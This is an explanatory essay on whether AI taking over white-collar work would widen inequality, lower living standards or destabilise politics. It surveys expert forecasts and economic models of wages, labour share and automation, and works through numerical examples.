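# Would AI Displacement of White-Collar Workers Raise Inequality, Lower Living Standards and Destabilise Politics?

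## The claim and the terms it needs

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft letters, write software, summarise contracts and answer customers, work that employers in rich countries pay tens of millions of people to do. Since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, economists, officials and the heads of AI companies have argued over what would happen if these systems took over a large part of office and professional work. The most pessimistic answer is that displacing white-collar workers would concentrate income and wealth in fewer hands, which would make ordinary people poorer and, in turn, destabilise politics.

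Each step in the chain has its own causes and can fail even if the others hold, but people tend to accept or reject the chain as a whole.

### Who makes the claim, and how strongly

The best-known version of the claim comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. In May 2025 he told Axios, for *Behind the Curtain* (2025), that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push US unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The low end of that range equals the peak unemployment rate of the 2007–2009 recession. In March 2026, Anthropic researchers estimated that if employers laid off every worker in the tenth of the workforce most exposed to AI, unemployment would rise from 4% to 13%.

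Amodei thought displacement could destabilise politics even if nobody became poorer. In one scenario from the interview, cancer is cured, the economy grows 10% a year, the budget is balanced and a fifth of people have no jobs. Amodei argued that democracy is "premised on the average person having leverage through creating economic value", and that people whose work nobody needs lose that leverage however rich the country is. According to Fortune (2026), a January 2026 essay by Amodei also warned of personal fortunes "well into the trillions" that buy a few people outsize political influence.

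Amodei's position has shifted since, as Lichtenberg (2026) traced in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why Anthropic's CEO was wrong*. The January essay described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that might leave a lasting underclass of unemployed or very poorly paid people. In May 2026 Amodei sounded calmer, suggesting that if AI did 90% of a job, people would expand the remaining 10% to fill their time. By June he again described lasting job loss as a likely result of the technology, and he wanted wage insurance and a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone.

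More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel laureates, signed a much more hedged statement on 13 July 2026. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, in *We Must Act Now* (2026), named the organisers as the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. The statement has four sentences, most of which ABC News printed in *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The signatories wrote that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could change the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. They listed large-scale job displacement among the risks and "major gains in living standards" among the opportunities. They did not mention inequality or democracy. Some signatories raised inequality separately. Agrawal, for example, commented that nobody can yet know whether AI will lift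 living standards broadly or severely concentrate wealth, because that depends on political choices.

Later that month Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, published an essay at odds with the views of the company's chief executive. McCrory wrote that "we don't see significant impact of AI on the U.S. labor market", as Lichtenberg reported. Unemployment stood at 4.2% in June, and it had not risen among people whose tasks Claude often automates relative to people in other jobs. McCrory attributed this to AI's uneven abilities. No occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue of job tasks has all of its tasks handled by Claude, and complex work still needs someone to direct the system and catch its errors.

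McCrory and Amodei can both be right, because McCrory described the record so far and looked one year ahead, while Amodei's window has almost four years left. The unemployment rate is also a narrow measure, since it counts people as unemployed only if they are looking for work. It leaves out a graduate who can't find a job and goes back to university.

Other economists fall between the two. According to beSpacific's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a repost from the newsletter Platformer, the Wall Street Journal asked 16 leading economists in June 2026 about AI's net effect on jobs. Half expected no net effect, five expected losses and three expected growth. Daron Acemoglu, a Nobel laureate at MIT known for low estimates of AI's effect on productivity, told Guggenheim (2026), for *AI & Tech Brief*, that 10% job displacement within a decade is likely.

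### The terms

White-collar work is office, clerical, technical and professional work that people do mainly with information. It includes the work of both an insurance clerk who answers claims and the insurer's lawyer. Many writers call it knowledge work. Estimates of its size vary with the definition. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) counts business and analytical jobs, which make up 20.4% of the US labour force. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a model published in September 2026, counts 62% of workers as knowledge workers. "Half of white-collar jobs" could therefore mean a tenth of the workforce or nearly a third.

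Displacement happens when machines take over tasks that employers used to pay people to do. If an insurer buys software that drafts its letters, it may lay off ten clerks, leave ten posts empty as clerks retire, or keep everyone on at lower pay. All three are displacement, though the news usually covers only the layoffs.

Exposure is a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do or already does. Anthropic's version starts from a list of the tasks in about 800 occupations. A task counts if a language model could at least double its speed and people already use Claude for it at work. Fully automated tasks get full weight, and tasks where Claude only assists get half. An occupation's score is the average across its tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Computer programmers score 75% and cooks score zero. The score does not measure job losses or changes in pay, so programmers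 could end up earning more or less.

AI is a substitute when it replaces a worker's labour and a complement when it makes that labour more valuable. The same letter-writing software can be a substitute for a clerk and a complement to an adjuster who uses it to settle twice as many disputes in a day.

Economists usually analyse displacement with a task model, in which production is a set of tasks, each done by workers or machines, whichever is cheaper. Suppose handling an insurance claim takes four tasks, each costing $10 in wages, and software then does two of them for $1 each. The cost of handling a claim falls from $40 to $22, and the wages paid per claim fall from $40 to $20.

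When claims cost less to handle, insurance gets cheaper and should sell better. The resulting rise in demand for labour is the productivity effect. In this example, the insurer's total wage bill recovers only if it handles twice as many claims as before. Amodei's calmer argument of May 2026 relies on an extreme form of the same mechanism, the Jevons paradox, named after the economist who noticed that coal use rose as steam engines became more efficient. If AI does 90% of every job, output must rise tenfold to keep everybody busy, which may be plausible for software but is much harder to imagine for tax returns.

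The labour share is the part of national or business income that goes to workers. The rest goes to owners of capital, such as shareholders and landlords. In the claims example, labour's share of the cost falls from 100% to 91%. For the whole US economy, Anthropic's economists start from about 60% and Karger and colleagues from 55.5%. They use different definitions, so only changes within one series are meaningful.

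Wage inequality is the gap in pay between workers. Wealth inequality is the gap between households in the value of what they own, such as homes, shares and pensions, minus their debts. A surgeon with student loans can be highly paid but have less wealth than a retired shopkeeper with a paid-off house.

Researchers measure both kinds of inequality in two main ways. The Gini coefficient takes the average gap between every possible pair of people and divides it by twice the average income:

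G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

where the x's are incomes, n is the number of people and μ is the mean. Zero means that everyone has the same, and a value close to 1 means that one person has nearly everything. Take five people with incomes of 20, 30, 40, 50 and 110. Their average is 50, the average gap over all pairs is 32, and the Gini is 0.32. A top share is simpler: here the richest fifth, one person, receives 110 out of 250, or 44%. Now move 10 from the person on 50 to the person on 20. The Gini drops to 0.27 and the top share does not change at all. Someone who tracks only top shares would miss a large shuffle among office workers, electricians and carers, while the Gini can hardly distinguish that shuffle from a change at the very top.

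Living standards are what people can consume. Economists mostly measure them by real income, which is income after taxes and transfers such as benefits and pensions, adjusted for inflation. A household becomes poorer if its pay rises 3% while prices rise 5%, and a little richer if its pay stays the same while AI makes legal advice nearly free.

Political instability ranges from votes for anti-establishment parties, through mass protest and violence, to the breakdown of democratic government. A populist party winning a fifth of the seats and an army cancelling an election both count, but evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

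Status decline is a felt loss of social standing. It can occur without a loss of income, as when a laid-off paralegal earns the same salary as before driving a delivery van but dreads being asked about work.

### Where the links come apart

Displacement can reduce wage inequality while increasing wealth inequality. Suppose an accountant earns $90,000 and an electrician $60,000. AI takes over much of the accounting and the accountant's pay falls to $75,000, while a building boom raises the electrician's to $70,000. The pay gap between them shrinks from $30,000 to $5,000. But if the owners of the accounting firm keep what they save on salaries, their shares gain value and wealth inequality widens.

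Anthropic's September model shows this pattern on a national scale. In its most extreme scenario, AI does nearly all knowledge work by itself, and US output in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Pay falls by more than 10% for knowledge workers, who make up most of the workforce, and rises for other workers. Labour's share of output drops from about 60% to 45%. These figures imply that workers as a group receive about $20 trillion either way, and owners of capital receive nearly all of the extra $11 trillion. Whether living standards also fall depends on how much of that $11 trillion reaches knowledge workers' households through taxes, benefits or shares they own. The model leaves out policy responses and any slump in spending, and some economists who reviewed it regarded the extreme case as a thought experiment.

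Households can lose income without turning on their government, and people can turn on it because they feel demoted rather than because they are short of money. Political instability can also affect the economy. Some of the economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed said social unrest might hold growth down.

### What forecasters expect

Karger and colleagues ran the fullest survey on these questions for the Forecasting Research Institute, which collects expert predictions. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they questioned 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy specialists, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Each person forecast the US economy in 2030 and 2050, then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI can do better work than any freelance software engineer,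 paralegal, customer service agent or clerical worker, as cheaply and reliably as people do it now, and robots can help in any home or factory. On average, economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance, moderate progress 47% and slow progress 39%.

Their median forecasts for the United States were:

| | Latest figure in the survey | 2030, all things considered | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, all things considered | 2050, rapid AI |
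| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Adults in work or seeking it | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Unemployment | not given | 5.0% | 6.0% | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| Labour share | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the top tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Real median household income | $80,610 | $83,967 | $87,000 | $93,175 | $100,000 |

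These economists expect rapid AI progress to raise inequality without lowering the typical household's living standards. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026), they expect wealth to become as concentrated as the country last saw in 1939, while median household income rises from $80,610 in 2023 to $100,000 in 2050. That is growth of about 0.8% a year, in an economy that by then grows at 3.5%. The AI specialists were gloomier about 2050, forecasting a labour share of 40%, unemployment of 8% and a median income of $95,000.

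The economists forecast that labour force participation will drop by seven percentage points while unemployment hardly changes, because people who stop looking for work are not counted as unemployed. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that drop, about 10 million jobs, to AI. The economists also do not expect a collapse specific to office work. Under rapid AI progress, they expect white-collar jobs to hold at about 20% of a smaller labour force in 2050, while blue-collar jobs shrink from 13% to 8%.

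The median forecasts conceal much of the uncertainty. Pooled together, the economists' forecasts put roughly a one-in-seven chance on participation below 45% in 2050 if progress is rapid. Only about 3% of the experts whom the researchers contacted completed the survey, although reweighting the economists to resemble the wider group changed the results little. Cunningham, one of the organisers of *We Must Act Now*, had argued that forecasters differ mainly over how fast AI will improve. Perhaps the most useful result is that Karger and colleagues found economists differ more over what very capable AI would do to the economy, so even a firm answer about the technology would leave most of the disagreement unresolved.

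In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a related panel when AI would outperform the top tenth of professionals. To qualify, AI had to do better than a 90th-percentile employee on at least 90% of the useful desk tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree this had happened before 2100. Assuming so, the median expert expected it in 2050, and superforecasters said 2047.

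Those dates do not refute Amodei, because a firm can stop hiring juniors long before AI beats its best partners. The dates may also be too late. The same experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would reliably finish software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had already reached 3.1 hours.

### Why offices differ from factories

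Industrial robots mostly took over the work of people without degrees, whereas the workers language models threaten tend to be better paid and more educated. Anthropic's researchers used survey data from just before ChatGPT's release to compare the most exposed quarter of US workers with the 30% who have no exposure. The exposed group earned 47% more on average and was 16 percentage points more likely to be female, and 17.4% of it held graduate degrees, compared with 4.5% of the unexposed group. The exposed group also includes lower-paid workers, since customer service agents and data-entry clerks rank near the top of the exposure list alongside programmers.

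Losses among white-collar workers in the upper half of the pay scale can narrow the wage distribution even while profits rise, as the example of the accountant and the electrician shows. Displaced office workers should also have more influence on elections than the same number of displaced machinists, because Americans with degrees and good incomes vote at higher rates than those without.

They may also have more status to lose. Anthropic's economists expect that in the harsher scenarios programmers and call-centre agents will have to become electricians or nurses. Even if their pay stayed the same, a programmer who became an electrician may feel a loss of status, while a call-centre agent who became a nurse would probably gain it.

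## Models of wages when AI takes over some tasks

An insurer that uses software for half of its claims work pays less in wages per claim. The effect on wages across the whole economy is harder to work out, because the displaced clerks look for other jobs, customers spend elsewhere what they save on insurance, and the insurer's owners invest their extra profit. Economists build models to add up these effects. The models give different results, mostly because they make different assumptions about investment, who makes AI, and whether AI advises people or works alone.

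### The task model

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed the version of the task model that most economists now use. The model ranks every task in the economy, from those where machines have the largest advantage over people to those where people have the largest advantage over machines. For each task, a firm compares the hourly wage divided by a worker's hourly output with the hourly cost of a machine divided by the machine's hourly output. Machines do the tasks that come before the point in the ranking where these two costs are equal, and people do the tasks that come after it.

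As AI improves, it takes over more tasks, leaving people to compete for fewer. This displacement effect lowers the labour share and pushes wages down, while the productivity effect pushes them up.

The displacement effect depends on how many tasks machines take over, while the productivity effect also depends on how much each switch saves. That is why Acemoglu and Restrepo worry about "so-so" automation, where a machine is just cheap enough to replace a worker but saves almost nothing. An example is a phone menu that replaces a receptionist and costs nearly as much to run. A machine that saved much more would displace the same receptionist but make other people noticeably richer.

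### A worked example

Suppose workers receive 60% of national income, and AI takes over tasks that used to account for a tenth of all wages, or 6% of national income. If AI does those tasks 30% more cheaply, the saving is 30% of 6%, or 1.8%, so the economy can produce about 1.8% more with the same people and equipment.

Start with the total stock of capital fixed. Labour's share drops from 60% to 54%, and the average wage becomes

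0.54 / 0.60 × 1.018 = 0.916

of what it was, a fall of about 8%. Owners of capital now receive 46% of a slightly larger total, so their income rises by about 17%. AI needs servers, buildings and electricity, and if the total cannot grow, these have to come out of other uses. Capital of every kind becomes scarce and earns more.

A return that has jumped 17% attracts investment. Suppose investors keep adding capital until its return is back to normal. To a first approximation, a gain in productivity has to show up either in wages or in the return on capital, each weighted by its share of income:

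0.6 × change in wage + 0.4 × change in return on capital = 1.8%

With capital fixed, the wage fell 8.4% and the return on capital rose 17.1%, which satisfies the equation. Once the return is back where it started, the whole gain goes to wages, which end up 3% above their starting level (1.8% / 0.6).

The same automation lowers the average wage by 8% or raises it by 3%, depending only on the amount of capital. For workers to earn 3% more than before while receiving 54% of income, output has to be about 14% higher and the capital stock nearly a third larger. Building that much capital takes years, and the income from it goes to whoever paid for it. Even when wages rise, owners' income grows much faster.

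Displaced workers can lose in both cases, because 8% and 3% are averages over all workers. The calculation treats workers as interchangeable, so a claims clerk could immediately take up any remaining task at the going wage. In practice, a clerk's experience in claims is worth very little in plumbing. Suppose the displaced workers earned a tenth of all wages and end up in jobs that pay a quarter less. For the average to rise 3%, everyone else's pay has to rise by about 6%. The long-run gain goes to people whose work was not taken over by AI and who now have more equipment to work with.

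If AI saved only 5% on the same tasks, output would rise 0.3% and the average wage, in the long run, 0.5%. Nearly all the disruption would remain and almost none of the gain. (With capital fixed, many firms would not bother to automate at all, since a 17% jump in the cost of machines would wipe out a 5% saving.)

### New tasks

The model also includes the reinstatement effect, in which new technology creates work that people do better than machines. In *Automation and New Tasks*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) found that new tasks always raise the labour share and the demand for labour. In the worked example, new tasks worth 6% of spending would bring the labour share back to 60% and raise the average wage by 1.8% without any extra capital.

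Many new kinds of work have appeared over the long run. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (2026) cites an estimate by David Autor and colleagues that about 60% of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The share among professionals was 74%.

The evidence on how fast new work arrives is less comforting than the evidence on the long-run total, and also weaker. In the same data, job titles added during the 1980s accounted for 3.8% of labour in 1990, and titles added during the 1990s accounted for 11.4% in 2000, 23 years after the first mass-market personal computers. Those figures look like a long delay followed by a surge, but another count, which compares different job catalogues, has new work falling from 8.2% of employment in 1990 to 4.4% in 2000.

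New work also tends to go to people other than those displaced. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, point out that displaced factory workers rarely became computer programmers, and they doubt that radiologists will become AI researchers. Nobody knows what the new tasks will be this time. In MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, Acemoglu asked, "Where will the new tasks for humans with generative AI come from?" Autor and Thompson reply that people have always failed to foresee new tasks: US statistical agencies did not recognise web designers as an occupation before 1990 or data scientists before 2018. Their point about forecasting is fair, but it doesn't help a displaced paralegal decide what to train for.

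### Three kinds of worker

In the task model, AI is a kind of capital. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, start instead from the fact that people make AI, and they group workers by their relationship to it rather than by education.

Jackson and Kanik divide workers into three groups. Replaceable workers ("substitutable labour") do things that AI can also do, such as customer service, routine coding, legal clerking and translation. Some of them can also help to make AI, for example by testing it. AI builders ("complementary labour"), such as machine-learning engineers and software architects, have skills that AI companies need and other firms also want. Everybody else ("final goods-specific labour"), including most doctors, teachers and managers, uses AI without competing with it or building it.

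The economy has two sectors, one making AI and one making everything else:

Y_AI = A · S_AI^α · C_AI^(1−α)

Y = B · (S + Y_AI)^s · C^c · F^f, with s + c + f = 1

In ordinary firms, S is the number of replaceable workers, C the number of builders and F the number of everybody else. S_AI and C_AI are the numbers of replaceable workers and builders who make AI. A and B are the productivity of the two sectors, and the exponents are the weights of the inputs. The most important part is the bracket in the second line, which means that ordinary firms can use AI in place of replaceable workers, one for one.

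AI productivity has two thresholds, A* and the higher A**. Below A*, hiring people is cheaper and nobody makes AI. Between the two, firms use both people and AI. Above A**, AI does all the replaceable work in ordinary firms, and the replaceable workers all have jobs making AI. A firm that can use either will not pay a worker more than the equivalent AI costs, so the replaceable workers' wage equals the price of AI, which falls as AI improves. The economy grows meanwhile, but early on AI is a tiny part of spending and adds very little to output. Replaceable workers' pay therefore falls in absolute terms, because AI pushes it down from the start.

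Jackson and Kanik draw their graphs for an economy where the three groups are equally large, all the weights in ordinary production are equal, and replaceable workers and builders count equally in making AI. Adoption then starts at A* = 2 and finishes at A** ≈ 3.5. Their formulas give the following pay, with everyone's pay before AI set to 100:

| | Before AI | At A** | At A**, with a 27% tax on builders' pay | At A**, with a 33% tax on builders' pay |
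| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replaceable workers | 100 | 55 | 100 | 110 |
| AI builders | 100 | 165 | 120 | 110 |
| Everybody else | 100 | 110 | 110 | 110 |

Output rises 10%, while the replaceable group's pay falls 45%. Beyond the second threshold, A**, the group's wage grows in line with output again, but it doesn't return to its pre-AI level until output is double what it was before AI. If AI can also do the replaceable work inside AI companies, there is no second threshold, and the AI sector keeps replacing labour with AI. If replaceable workers have no part in making AI, their pay keeps falling.

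During the transition, retraining replaceable workers to build AI does not narrow the pay gap between builders and the workers who remain replaceable. The ratio of the two groups' pay depends only on how productive AI is and on the mix of labour that goes into it. Turning a thousand call-centre agents into engineers helps those thousand people, but it also makes AI cheaper to build, so the ratio stays the same.

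Taxes work better because total output has grown, so there is more to share. In the last two columns of the table, a 27% tax on builders, passed on to replaceable workers, restores those workers' old pay of 100 and leaves builders 20% ahead, while a 33% tax gives every group the same 10% gain. As AI improves, the tax rate needed to hold replaceable workers at their old pay first rises and later falls, since builders' incomes eventually outgrow the shortfall. The rate needed to keep a fixed ratio between the two groups' pay only rises.

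A monopoly AI producer charges more and makes less than competing producers would, so firms replace fewer people. The replaceable wage falls less, builders gain less, output is lower and the producer keeps part of the gain as profit. Early on, that profit is too small to pay for the transfers. In one of Jackson and Kanik's simulations, adoption starts at an AI productivity of 1, but profits alone cannot cover the losses of replaceable workers until productivity reaches about 5.9. Until then the government also has to tax the builders. Capping the price of AI at the competitive level, or taxing away all the profit, restores the larger output of the competitive case. With transfers, every group of workers then does better than under monopoly.

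These taxes look painless partly because the model assumes that everyone works the same hours whatever the tax rate, nobody emigrates and nobody is unemployed. Under competition the model also has no capital, so all income is wages and the builders are the only group to tax. In reality, much of the gain would go to owners of chips, power stations and land. Jackson and Kanik accept this, and say a tax on "builders" should be read as a tax on whoever owns the scarce resources that AI production needs.

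### Expertise as the thing that changes hands

In Jackson and Kanik's model, an occupation is either replaceable or not. David Autor, a labour economist at MIT, has argued for years that the details inside an occupation matter more, and that AI could narrow pay gaps by letting people with less training do work now done by highly paid experts.

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) model a job as a bundle of tasks, some of which need more training than others. Whoever holds the job has to do all the tasks that machines don't. For example, professors file their own travel receipts because only they know what the money was for. Workers can do any task at or below their own level of expertise and none above it. Automation can therefore raise or lower pay. If a machine takes over the easy tasks, the remaining tasks are harder on average, so fewer people qualify and those who do earn more.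 If it takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job and the pay falls.

Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both did routine work that computers could take over. Between 1980 and 2018, the number of accounting clerks in the United States fell from 1.62 million to 1.11 million, and their average real pay rose from $13.07 to $18.17 an hour. Software came to do the filing and arithmetic, and the clerks' remaining work was problem-solving. Over the same period, the number of inventory clerks rose from 538,000 to 1.48 million and their pay fell from $14.30 to $12.43 an hour, as scanners replaced their pricing and tracking work, leaving counting and shelving.

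To test the idea on 303 occupations, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of job tasks from 1977 and 2018 and recorded which tasks each occupation had lost, kept or gained. They scored a task as expert if its description was full of rare words specific to one field, and as inexpert if it used everyday language. Wages rose by 18% in an occupation whose required expertise rose by one standard deviation, and employment tended to fall as requirements rose. The number of tasks had a separate effect on employment, which grew in occupations that gained tasks and shrank in those that lost them. The vocabulary measure is a clever but indirect measure of training. Autor and Thompson also concede that the accounting clerks' case may have another explanation, which is that productivity rose and firms did not need any more bookkeeping.

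The theory predicts that AI will affect people in the same office differently. A senior software engineer can hand boilerplate code to AI and spend more time on design, so the engineer's pay should rise. Writing working code is the expert part of a junior programmer's job, so Autor and Thompson predict lower entry-level pay but possibly more people entering the field, whereas Amodei warned of large entry-level job losses. In medicine, AI that diagnoses well could lower doctors' pay and let nurse practitioners do work now closed to them.

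Pay gaps narrow in the medical case and widen in the software one, so AI's overall effect on them depends on which kind of case is more common. For the gap to narrow in the medical case, the law has to let nurse practitioners diagnose, which Autor and Thompson expect medical guilds to resist. Demand for care also has to grow when care gets cheaper, or the new entrants will only share the existing fees. Finally, nurse practitioners have to remain necessary. In chess, teams of a person and a computer beat either one alone for a short while, until computers no longer gained anything from the person. Autor and Thompson are highly confident that most adults in 2030 will work in jobs not fundamentally different from today's, but they are less sure about 2040 and 2050.

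### Whether AI advises or works alone

Enrique Ide and Eduard Talamàs model that last condition in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2023). Each person in the model has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, equal to the share of problems they can solve alone. People who get stuck can ask someone who knows more, but each question takes some of the expert's time. The least knowledgeable therefore become workers who try the problems first, and the most knowledgeable become solvers who handle what the workers cannot. If answering a question takes half as long as working on a problem, a solver can support ten workers who solve 80% of their problems alone, but only four who solve half.

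The model treats AI as a supply of agents that all have the same knowledge. In the main version the agents are autonomous, meaning they can work on problems themselves or advise people. There are more agents than people can use, so some work alone, and the rent for an agent settles at what it can produce alone. A person with the same knowledge as the AI can earn no more than that rent.

The table below uses the case that Ide and Talamàs plot, in which knowledge is spread evenly across the population and a question takes half as long as a problem. Pay is calculated from their wage formulas and measured in solved problems.

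| Share of problems a person can solve alone | Pay before AI | Pay with basic AI, which solves 42.5% | Pay with advanced AI, which solves 85% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 0.36 | 0.27 | 0.43 |
| 42.5% | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| 85% | 1.00 | 1.48 | 0.85 |
| 100% | 1.58 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Basic AI hurts the lowest-paid workers, who now compete with it for routine work and get worse help because the best solvers switch to supervising AI agents. Advanced AI raises their pay by making cheap expert advice available to everybody, but it lowers the pay of the second-rank experts whom it matches. The highest-paid workers gain in both cases, and the gap between them and the lowest-paid widens. They earn 4.4 times as much as the lowest-paid before AI, 7.5 times as much with basic AI and 4.7 times as much with advanced AI.

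The wage gap closes when AI is only allowed to advise. Such an AI does not compete with people for routine work, and its advice is cheap because the AI has no other use. The least knowledgeable workers then gain the most, which fits experiments in which AI assistants helped novices more than experts. But total output is lower than with autonomous AI, so companies have a reason to build agents instead, and they are doing so. Ide and Talamàs present this as a trade-off for regulators between output and equality.

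All of this assumes that there are more problems worth solving than people and AI agents can handle together, so everyone has a job. When Ide and Talamàs drop that assumption, everyone who knows less than the AI becomes unemployed.

### Acemoglu's low estimate

These models describe who gains and who loses, but not how large the total effect will be. The best-known low estimate of that effect comes from *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated in 2024. It uses a version of Hulten's theorem, the same rule that gives the 1.8% in the worked example. Under this rule, the gain in productivity is the share of tasks that AI affects multiplied by the average saving on each.

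Acemoglu assumed that firms would find it profitable to use AI for only about 5% of tasks within ten years, as MIT Sloan reports, and estimated a productivity gain of at most 0.66% over the decade. Dividing the gain by the share of tasks gives an average saving of about 13% of a task's cost. The estimated gain in GDP is somewhat larger, between 1.1% and 1.6%. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (2025) projects a similar GDP gain of 1.5% by 2035, rising to nearly 3% by 2055.

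Acemoglu expects AI to widen wage gaps less than earlier automation did, because its effects are spread more evenly across demographic groups. But he finds no evidence that AI will narrow them, and he expects owners of capital to gain relative to workers. Making low-skilled workers more productive can even increase inequality. If call-centre agents become twice as fast and the number of calls stays the same, the company needs half as many agents.

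Progress in AI has put several of the assumptions in doubt. The 5% figure applies to tools that answered questions and drafted text, but AI agents now finish software tasks that take a skilled person hours. Even Acemoglu now thinks 10% job displacement within a decade is likely. The assumed savings are also in doubt because they came from early trials in which a person did the work with a chatbot's help. When an agent does the whole task, the saving can approach the full wage.

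Acemoglu also left out gains from better science because they might not arrive within ten years. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post written when the paper came out, objected that this makes the estimate misleading if large gains arrive in years ten to fifteen. The exclusion is harder to defend now that AI systems have solved research problems that mathematicians could not. *Contra Acemoglu on AI* goes through four ways in which AI could raise productivity. The 0.66% covers only two of them, automating more tasks and helping people with the tasks they keep. It omits new tasks and better machines for work that is already automated.

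Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes. In Jackson and Kanik's model, a 1% improvement in AI raises output by AI's share of total spending. In their example, that share rises from close to zero at the start of adoption to a third by the end, so each further 1% improvement raises output by more than the last.

The gains may still be small, because regulation, legal liability and firms' slowness to reorganise can limit the use of even a capable system. A larger gain is also not always better for workers. In the worked example, AI could double the gain in output by taking over twice as many tasks or by saving twice as much on each. Either way, the average wage ends up about 6% higher once capital has caught up. Until then, it is down about 17% in the first case and about 7% in the second.

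## Models of near-complete automation and who owns the machines

In the worked example of the task model, AI took over a tenth of paid work, and displaced workers could compete for the rest. If AI can do nearly all knowledge work, most office workers have no similar job to move to. Depending on the model, wages then collapse, level off or rise faster than they do today.

### Automation against investment

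Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, model the path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as AI that can do every task people can do. They rank tasks by the computing power a machine needs to do them. Adding up a spreadsheet, for example, needs far less than walking over rough ground. As computers improve, machines can do tasks higher in the ranking, leaving fewer that only people can do.

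Output needs every task, and plenty of one makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Economists measure how poorly with the elasticity of substitution, σ. At zero, tasks combine in fixed proportions, like the ingredients of a recipe. At 1 or above, a limitless supply of one task could make up for a shortage of the others. Korinek and Suh set σ at 0.5, which gives a short formula for output as long as labour is scarce:

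Y = A / (Φ²/K + (1 − Φ)²/L)

Φ is the share of tasks that machines can do, K is capital, L is the number of workers and A is general productivity. The simulations start with machines able to do 61% of tasks and workers receiving 66% of income. The table shows the formulas' results as Φ rises, with every starting value set to 100.

| Share of tasks machines can do | Capital | Output | Average wage |
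| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 61% (start) | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 82%, no new investment | 100 | 131 | 36 |
| 82%, after investment has caught up | 598 | 415 | 357 |
| 100% | any amount | rises with capital | 36 |

Without new investment, pay falls by almost two-thirds by the time machines can do 82% of tasks. Everyone has crowded into the remaining 18%, so an extra worker there adds no more than an extra machine adds elsewhere. From then on, a worker earns what a machine earns, and automating the remaining tasks does not change pay. But if investors have had time to build six times as much capital, the same technology more than triples pay, because the extra machine output needs human work to go with it. Once machines can do every task, no amount of investment raises pay.

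Korinek and Suh simulate four paths. In "business as usual", machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, and output and wages both grow by about 2% a year. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise a little and then collapse before the 20 years are up, while output growth climbs to 18% a year. If it takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In the fourth path, which is closest to the white-collar case, wages collapse after a burst of automation, perhaps AI taking over cognitive jobs. Many hard tasks remain unautomated, however, and wages recover from about year nine as capital builds up.

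In the model, wages grow fastest when machines take over a steady 9% of the remaining tasks each year. Above that pace wage growth slows, and above 18% wages collapse permanently. These thresholds depend on how much people save, and the model's households save an implausible 56% of their income in the long run. If they saved 20%, investment would do little more than replace worn-out equipment, and steady automation at any speed would eventually outpace it.

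Korinek and Suh extend their model in ways that either raise or lower wages. If AI also speeds up research, general productivity rises and so do wages, even after full automation. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, and its owners receive 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. A government could keep wages growing on the 20-year path by slowing automation from year 14, but the economy would eventually give up almost all the output it could have had.

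### Wages tied to the cost of computing

In Korinek and Suh's model, the wage floor is whatever a machine doing the same work would earn. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) works out what sets that floor. He assumes that AI can eventually do all valuable work if it has enough computing power, and that computing power keeps growing but is never free.

A firm that needs an audit can hire an auditor or spend compute on it. If the compute could produce $40 of goods elsewhere, nobody will pay the auditor more than $40. The auditor can also count on getting about that much, because hiring a person frees the compute for other uses. In symbols, the wage is

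w = A × c

where c is the compute needed to replicate the most demanding work the person can do, and A is what a unit of compute produces elsewhere.

General progress in software does not lower this wage. If every job takes half as much compute, each unit of compute produces twice as much, and the wage stays the same. Workers lose when the compute needed for their job falls relative to other jobs, so office workers would lose if audits need little compute and walking over rough ground needs a lot.

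Output grows with compute while wages level off, so labour's share of income heads towards zero. This could take a long time. Restrepo cites estimates of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations per second for a human brain, and a 2023 estimate of about 10²¹ for all the economy's computers. By those figures, computing capacity would have to grow by a factor of between ten thousand and a million to match the brains of a billion workers.

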